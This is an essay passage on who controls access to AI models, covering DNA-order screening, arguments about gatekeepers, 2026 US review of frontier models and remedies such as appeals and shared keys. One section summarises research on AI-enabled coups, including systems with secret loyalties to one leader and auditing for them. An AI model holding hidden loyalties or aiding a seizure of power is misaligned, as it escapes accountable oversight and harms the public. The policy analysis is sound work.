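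Governments can also intervene where people obtain materials. Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital description needs physical DNA, and laboratories commonly order it from specialised companies. A company that screens its orders compares each one with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, staff can ask what it is for, refuse it or alert the authorities.

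Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, and nobody has to read their conversations with it. A society that can no longer see and refuse dangerous uses of a model can still catch some of them at the DNA company. The need for uranium similarly helped governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that doing so also took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

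DNA is harder to restrict than uranium because thousands of laboratories need it for ordinary research. Screening of DNA orders is only as strict as the least careful supplier, and a federation of model hosts has the same weakness. Software that looks for known sequences may miss a new design with a similar effect. Some laboratories also have their own machines for making DNA, so controls on mail-order companies would become less useful if those machines became cheap and common. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, but owners might try to remove it, as people do with safeguards in open models.

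Law could close some of these gaps. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which used federal research funding to push laboratories towards suppliers that screen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise or replace the screening rules. A rule tied to American funding also can't bind a foreign supplier whose customers don't receive that funding.

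### When premise 6 is true

Premise 6 is false when a society can absorb some successful attacks and strengthen its defences faster than attackers improve. Most fraud and hacking meet this condition today, though the November outages suggest that defenders have little time. The premise is also false when an attack needs something scarce that an accountable body can monitor, even if one success would be catastrophic. Biological attacks may meet this second condition while attackers still need DNA from suppliers that screen orders and skills that a model can't easily give them.

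The premise is true if a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the attacker needs only a general-purpose computer, and defences take longer to build than the lag lasts. An attack on the control systems of a national power grid could come close to meeting these conditions if operators left old machines online and could not restore power quickly. The operators could make the premise false by disconnecting those machines and keeping spare equipment, without knowing who had the model. For an engineered pathogen, the equivalent preparations would have to protect most of the population before the first attack.

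## Who holds the controls

Most of these measures give someone power over other people, though disconnecting an old machine from the internet does not. A developer can close a hosted account or refuse an enclave its next key, and an authority that licensed chips could stop a whole data centre. Some people therefore object that wide access can be separated from loss of control only by putting a few companies or governments in charge of that access.

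### The case against gatekeepers

The objection has four premises:

- **A.** Whoever controls access can withdraw it.
- **B.** Whoever can withdraw access has power over the people who depend on it.
- **C.** That power is unaccountable unless somebody makes it accountable.
- **D.** People who wanted wide access wanted access that no unaccountable party could take away.

If all four are true, controlled access isn't what these people wanted, however many users it has.

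Premise A is true almost by definition, since withdrawing access is one of the four powers that make up control. Premise B is a matter of degree. A student who loses one chatbot can sign up for another, but a hospital that has built its records system around a model might need months to replace it. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American companies' working use of AI APIs. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models and so benefits from concern about reliance on a few providers. Still, a company that lost access to all three would have few hosted alternatives.

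Premise C matters to the public as well as to customers. Control requires an accountable body, so a gatekeeper that answers to nobody has not kept control, even if it can switch a model off at any time.

### Shevlane's reply

Shevlane accepts that developers may make bad decisions about access, especially when they profit from selling it. But he points out that developers can enforce rules set by others, as shops do when they follow laws against selling alcohol to children. Governments could similarly decide which AI capabilities developers may offer, in what form and to whom, or independent civil society bodies could set the standards.

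He also doubts that giving everyone a copy of a model would spread power. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished the freedom to do something from a power over what others may do. A cyclist is free to use a road, for example, while the council has the power to close it to bicycles. Someone who downloads a model gains only a freedom like the cyclist's.

Shevlane considers collective decisions about AI's design and deployment closer to political democracy than wide use of AI, though people call both "democratising AI". Publishing a model's weights makes such decisions harder to enforce, because people with their own copies can ignore them. If the developer keeps the weights, the public can use the law to take over the developer's power.

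There have been a few small experiments in collective decision-making. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules. The participants influenced how the model behaved, but Anthropic still decided whether to hold the vote and who could use its products.

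Shevlane also argues that free distribution often helps people who are already powerful, because many AI tools are most useful to those with money, data or legal authority. Handcuffs are widely available, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee who has AI surveillance software can't use it to monitor the boss. A developer that controls access could at least refuse a government that wanted its model for political repression.

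### Protection from the gatekeeper

Shevlane's reply works well against people who think downloading a model gives them a say in how society uses AI. It works less well against people who fear the gatekeeper, because they may not want power over others. They want what Hohfeld called an immunity, meaning that someone else lacks the power to change their legal position. A person with a downloaded model has something similar in practice, because no company can take the model back. This isn't a legal immunity, since a government could still ban possession, but customers who use a model on a company's servers have no comparable protection.

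The handcuffs argument is also incomplete, because the police would still have handcuffs if shops stopped selling them. Similarly, large companies and governments often get restricted models before anyone else, so the choice may be between powerful groups having a model to themselves and everyone having it. An employee can't put the boss under surveillance, but could use a general-purpose model to check a contract or prepare a complaint. Controlling access also lets a developer refuse a repressive government's opponents as well as the government itself.

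Exclusive access to AI could help a small group seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group might not need them. The three researchers worry about systems that obey a single leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having sole access to the most capable models.

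In its July 2026 position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. Anthropic was writing about authoritarian governments, but a leader who wanted to end a democracy could use a secret model in the same way.

Open release offers only limited protection against a coup. Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, which might be long enough to carry one out, and few citizens could afford the chips to compete with a government. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing capabilities among several independent parties, setting rules for legitimate use and auditing models for secret loyalties. Courts, legislatures and rival companies could then check one another without everyone having a copy of the most capable models.

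### The June order and GPT-5.6

In 2026 the US government also took on a role in controlling access to AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

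The order makes this voluntary and rules out a mandatory licence. According to Tech Policy Press, a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some officials had compared the plan to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The order also aims to widen access by helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But, as is common in executive orders, it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company left off the list of partners couldn't use the order to challenge its exclusion.

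Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began the launch on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies. In a memo cited by Quartz (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials were approving customers individually.

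OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes this more mildly, as a limited preview that the government requested, with partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government". OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It said it agreed to the preview because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

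Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenAI's voluntary limits with the order that had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models two weeks earlier. But that order gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree, because it showed that the government could shut down a product without the company's consent. A government request made soon after such an order can have much of the same force.

In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* cited two unnamed sources who said the administration had begun choosing which companies could use the latest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would now need government approval. One of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge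 of these decisions. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

Both accounts could be partly true, since companies may have no legal duty to submit their lists but still be afraid not to. The Next Web argues that the government has in effect gained control over distribution without legislation or a regulator. If CNBC's sources are right, this is good evidence for premise C. Nobody outside the government would know why it had turned a company away, and the company would have no obvious place to complain.

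The policy divided people who usually agree about AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting American models would help China win the race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that investors and executives wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called government involvement "super important" but said it had to balance safety with broad access.

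### Rules that the public can't read

On 4 August officials presented the review framework to leading AI companies, which agreed to it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". In September the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and a coalition from the left and the right was calling for its release (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Companies were eager to become trusted partners, but *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* (The Information) describes widespread confusion about the programme.

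The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. But officials hadn't clearly defined either condition, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). During a review, even the developer's staff would reportedly have limited access to the model. That could reduce the danger of a few people inside a company having the model to themselves, though officials would still have it.

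Secrecy has some justification. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos told Axios that companies might try to game the government's benchmarks, and publishing detailed hacking tests could also help attackers. These are reasons to hide the test questions, but not the passing standard or how officials choose partners.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan found that the exemption drew opposing complaints, because it seems to cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most, while some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would also favour closed ones. Open-weight developers could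 therefore lose business whether or not the government reviews their models.

The exemption has an advantage for someone worried about gatekeepers. A company that wasn't among OpenAI's first 20 partners could still download an open model, so it depended less on the government's decision, which weakened premise B. The open model would be several months behind, and that could matter a great deal to a security company whose competitors had GPT-5.6. But a gatekeeper controls any particular capability only until an open model catches up, so the rapid spread that makes AI harder to control also makes gatekeepers less powerful.

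### Countries that depend on foreign models

Foreigners have less influence over an American gatekeeper than Americans do, because they can't vote out the US government. After the June suspension cut off Anthropic's customers abroad, the policy expert Saif Khan told a panel at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that he was hearing many more calls for "AI sovereignty". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* uses the term for countries' wish to control how people build, deploy and govern AI within their borders. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Khan expected much of the world to shift, at least marginally, towards Chinese open-weight models.

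Many governments already use open weights to have their own AI models without paying for the most expensive part of training. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. Chinese models are popular too, and Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at nearly a billion.

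The Centre for Future Generations warns European governments that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, compares these models to the telephone equipment China supplied to poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years, and a rival supplier that was also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power over its own network.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A phone network needs parts and maintenance from its supplier, but a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer disappears. The country still depends on the developer for the next version. That dependence may not matter much for translating documents, but a government that defends its networks with an 18-month-old model could fall behind attackers who have newer ones.

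On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licences for open-source exports, so it wouldn't end open release.

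CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) nevertheless treats the draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights. It reports that officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and that one option was to bar public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see the government settling on an approach in which developers freely release basic models, officials review advanced ones, and the most sensitive stay in China.

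Foreigners could then still use China's best hosted models, if officials allowed it, but would no longer get the weights. A country that had switched from American services to Chinese weights because nobody could withdraw them would again need a foreign government's permission to use newer models. It would keep its old copies, so its position would worsen gradually.

### Remedies

No remedy can remove premise A for a dangerous model without giving up control, because stopping misuse requires someone who can withdraw access. But governments can limit when a gatekeeper may withdraw access, hold the gatekeeper accountable for its decisions, or reduce how much people depend on it.

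| Remedy | Premise it weakens | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory process | C | Protects mainly people in the country that passes the law |
| Appeal | C | Must be fast to be useful |
| Published criteria | C | Officials may ignore them if nobody can appeal |
| Guaranteed access | A, by limiting the grounds for withdrawal | Somebody has to keep the model running |
| Shared keys | A, because no single holder can withdraw access | Slower in an emergency |
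| International body | C, for people abroad | The leading countries must accept its decisions |
| Open weights below a danger threshold | A for those models, and B for people who can use them instead | Somebody has to set the threshold |

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan's readers that she prefers a civilian agency to the national security services because people can see and question what it does. A statute would also require a public vote, unlike an agreement between officials and a few companies. But legislators can give an agency broad discretion, so the details of a law matter more than whether one exists.

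Appeals against the suspension of AI models could follow the rules for film censorship. In 1965 the US Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to act quickly and go to court to justify a ban, instead of leaving the distributor to challenge it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Under a similar rule for hosted models, the government could suspend a model immediately but would have to convince a judge within days that the suspension was justified. The Fable 5 suspension lasted less than three weeks, so an appeal that took months would have been useless.

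Nuclear fuel provides a precedent for guaranteed access. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. To qualify, a country must accept the agency's safeguards on its nuclear material. Countries could similarly agree to inspections in return for a promise that their hospitals wouldn't lose access to AI over an unrelated dispute. Unlike stored uranium, however, a hosted model needs an operator. The sealed devices that Petrie and colleagues propose might solve this if anyone can build them.

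Shared keys would require several parties to agree before anyone could withdraw a model, as with the thresholds for a group of universities. The internet's address system already uses this idea. Its master signing key is kept in secure hardware, and staff can use it only when at least three of seven officers, drawn from different countries, are present. But for many years both sites that held the key were in the United States, and officers from different countries give a foreign customer little protection if one government can seize the equipment.

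An international body would help people who have no say in US or Chinese policy, provided neither government controlled it. China hopes to lead the drafting of international AI rules through WAICO, an organisation it promotes, and Chatham House links this ambition to the wide use of Chinese models. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. These may help prevent an accident, but they give a hospital in Kenya no way to challenge either government's decision to cut off the hospital's access to AI.

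Publishing the weights of less dangerous models gives the strongest protection, because no gatekeeper can take them back. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models keep customers from being locked in to one provider. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this, since people who run their own models need chips. Whoever sets the danger threshold still has considerable power, and a government could set it low to protect its favourite companies. Setting the threshold would therefore need published criteria and a right of appeal too.

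For most users, a gatekeeper would be much less threatening if they could quickly appeal its decisions and had an open model good enough for their work. This wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts even accountable governments and wants the most capable model. That person wants a copy that nobody can take away, as would anyone planning to misuse a dangerous model.
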